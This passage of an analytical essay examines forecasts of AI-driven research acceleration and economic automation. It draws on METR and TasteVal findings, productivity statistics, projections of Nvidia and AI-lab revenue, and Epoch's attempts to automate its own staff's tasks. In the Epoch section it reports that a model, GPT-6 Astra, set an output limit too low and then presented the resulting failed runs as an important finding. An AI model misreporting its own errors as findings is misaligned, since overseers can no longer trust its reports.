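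Anthropic was also not working with a fixed amount of compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that does not rule out growth in research compute, which is used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, and AI's share of the total would fall from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers this growth in research compute mainly from Anthropic's incentives, so AI's true share could be higher. But METR's result is what one would expect if AI and additional experiments had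 sped up research together, and it does not show how much AI could speed up research without the additional experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

Automated researchers could also get around a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and training small language models. The AI model being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

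Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months over the whole period.

This suggests that better judgment can partly make up for scarce compute, but the tasks were much easier to learn from than most frontier research because they had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the 540 official AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions.

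TasteVal fixes the amount of compute in each run, but it does not reproduce the situation Erdil asked about, because the models do not improve themselves and research effort does not increase a hundredfold while a company's chips stay the same. A factor of 2.3 means reaching a given score in less than half the time on the same chip. A company would not necessarily get the same results with less than half its chips, because running experiments one after another gives researchers more chances to learn from each result.

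In a side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments without giving it more experimental compute. It became 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more total cost. A software-only singularity needs this kind of substitution of thinking for experimental compute, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

Both studies count against Erdil's doubts about how much AI was helping researchers. In April 2025, Patel described a highly paid AI researcher who said that models saved him 24 to 36 hours a week in areas he did not know well. Erdil replied that the data he had seen did not show research speeding up that much. He and Barnett had also argued that programmers had automated parts of research for years, most recently with language models, without dramatically accelerating it. Erdil may have been right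 about early 2025, since METR dates the faster progress from that October and Jaffe and Sherburn found a break in their trend in December. But by late 2026, partial automation seemed to be speeding up research considerably, at least at Anthropic, so the earlier lack of acceleration is no longer good evidence of a bottleneck.

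## Why did they expect broad automation to matter more than automated research?

Erdil and Barnett thought that even fully automated research would account for only a small part of AI's effect on the economy. In their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they argued against the heads of the leading AI companies. Amodei had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI's effect on science to surpass everything else.

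Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were important, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time. He did not think a shortage of good reasoning was the main thing holding back the world economy.

### How much growth comes from research?

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research and development. Erdil and Barnett doubled that to 0.4 points, about a fifth of the total, to include public research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

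They also estimated that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They concluded that automating ordinary work would create the most value, because the economy spends the most on it. The larger economy could then invest more in everything else, including chips.

They thought the most valuable use of an AI that could do all R&D would be outside research, because it could do most other jobs too. Companies also keep only a small part of the benefit from their own research, so they have less reason to use AI labour for it. They agreed that the AI would still be highly valuable if used only for R&D, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

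However, the comparison depends on how many AI workers there are. Doubling ordinary labour takes about 20 times as many workers as doubling research labour. The table uses Erdil and Barnett's figures to show how many times larger output would become if all the AI workers did ordinary work, or if they all did research. The last column uses a higher estimate they mention, in which 1% more R&D raises output by 0.3%.

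| AI workers per existing ordinary worker | All do ordinary work | All do research | All do research, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that the percentages hold even for very large increases, and that laboratories and equipment grow with the number of researchers, which favours research. Even so, a small AI workforce would add more to output by doing research, while a large one might add more by doing ordinary work. Companies might still choose ordinary work from the start, because they can keep more of the profit from it.

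### Objections to the growth figures

Critics of the essay objected that the past share of research reflects a world in which researchers are scarce. A scientist takes almost thirty years to raise and train, and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI would remove those limits. Erdil and Barnett answer that a shortage of experiments and equipment would then hold research back, but their evidence is weak.

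Another objection is that a cure for cancer is worth far more to patients than it adds to economic output. Barnett replied that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. He said he was not downplaying technological progress, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour. This is a good reply if broad automation would also produce the cure, but he still measures value by output, which leaves out most of what a longer life is worth.

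Research could also matter most for strategic reasons. A country that automated research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons might gain a great deal of power while most jobs stayed the same, and competition between countries would encourage it to automate that research first. This objection cannot be answered with growth statistics, because research's earlier share of output would hardly matter if automated research could set off an explosion by itself. Erdil and Barnett therefore need their separate argument that such an explosion is unlikely.

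### Ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett expected a "general automation explosion", in which more computing power would let AI do a gradually widening range of tasks, and companies would then automate those tasks across the economy. They thought several waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI caused explosive growth or very rapid scientific progress.

The Epoch AI researchers expected broad automation to come before automated research, partly because they thought research takes more skills than many other jobs. They advised AI companies that automating ordinary office work would be more profitable than building "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoners for scientists. They also thought ordinary abilities were probably more important to track than performance on research tasks.

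But companies might automate AI research early even if other jobs need fewer skills. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even while AI workers are still expensive. Research also tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Governments regulate research lightly, and AI companies understand the work and have records of it they can use to train AI.

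### Turning revenue into a date

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil looked for a trend that would show when AI could do all remote work. He chose the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, which sells to most of the AI industry and publishes its results every quarter.

Erdil then estimated how much revenue full automation would bring in. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

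If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 the growth had been roughly linear, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four). At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and preferred a projection in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

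His example of a slowdown was the internet industry. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to about $800 billion, and then growth slowed tenfold. Adjusted for inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

The $20 trillion threshold is based on the assumption that AI will earn about as much as people do for the same work. If competition makes AI much cheaper than people, AI could do all remote work while earning far less. David Roodman and Lynette Bye found for Epoch AI that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. AI could also earn trillions from work that nobody does today, without having automated every existing job. And Nvidia's revenue depends on what its customers expect to need, so it can rise before AI does much useful work.

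Erdil checked his date by asking when AI systems would have as much computing power as human brains. He expected that in 20 years a dollar would buy about 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 a second. At his estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, that is roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform only about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, equal to about four million brains.

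This check assumes that AI will initially need at least as much computation as a person to do the same job. Erdil based this on Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated their advantage at only a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in tasks where an AI has to act on its own. Even if he was right, most people do not work remotely, so matching those who do would take far less computation than matching every brain. The check shows that 20 years is plausible, but it does not rule out a much earlier date.

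### Revenue in 2026

Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is an increase from $228 billion to $463 billion at an annual rate. The linear trend would have added only $80 billion.

Revenue is therefore still close to the fastest of Erdil's three curves. If it kept growing by 103% a year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly sooner than he calculated in 2025. If growth instead slowed by 30% with each doubling from now on, revenue would reach that level in about 2043. The 2026 results are good evidence against the linear trend, but we cannot tell from them when a slowdown will begin. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as about $130 billion, which would be a rise of 12%, compared with 20% the quarter before.

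OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster. You and Bye report that their combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026 (*An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). In October, Mills put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). EconoTimes put Anthropic's at about $81 billion at the end of that month (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

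This growth casts some doubt on another of Erdil's arguments. In 2025 he estimated that AI generated about $10,000 a year in revenue for each H100 chip's worth of computing power, roughly equal to world output per person. The figure had barely changed since ChatGPT was released, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI had automated the economy. Since then, the two companies' revenue has grown much faster than Nvidia's sales, so revenue per chip has probably risen, though newer chips also provide more computing power per dollar.

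Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion. He would not be very surprised by $100 billion, and gave that perhaps a 40% chance. OpenAI is at $50 billion. If its revenue kept tripling every year, as it did in the year to August 2026, it would pass $500 billion in late 2028.

You and Bye think the acceleration in 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for widespread use. If so, growth could slow once most programmers have adopted them, unless AI becomes similarly useful in other office work. Anthropic itself warned in its latest filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Yet it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

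### Did coding and research come first?

Epoch has tested whether AI can do the work of its staff. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and writing short research articles. The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Both models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch did automate one task, making basic charts, and removed it from the test. The next month,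 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

Models have improved much faster on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% in October 2025, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best score was still below 5% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. If the projects are typical of freelance work, AI may soon take over a good deal of ordinary remote work as well. Epoch's results suggest it will be harder to replace employees whose jobs combine many tasks.

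Coding is ahead for now. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue largely because of its coding tools. AI companies also use such tools heavily in their own research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

If METR is right about the faster progress at Anthropic, Erdil was probably wrong to expect no substantial speed-up until AI had automated much of the economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market earns almost $200 billion a year, only about 1% of the figure Erdil gives for total remote-work wages.

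The order he and Barnett predicted could still hold for full automation, since AI has not fully automated research either. Programming is also an ordinary job in much of the economy. Most customers for coding tools are presumably not doing AI research, so revenue from these tools fits their claim that AI will earn most of its money outside AI research.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rejected Erdil and Barnett's advice to concentrate on ordinary work. Their benchmark, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, leaves out fields such as government and real estate and includes chip design, biology and AI that improves itself. They argue that the strongest models already cost too much to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven. High prices would favour automating research first, as would a small AI workforce in the table above. But the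 workforce may not stay small. Jason Li and Bye calculated for Epoch that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.
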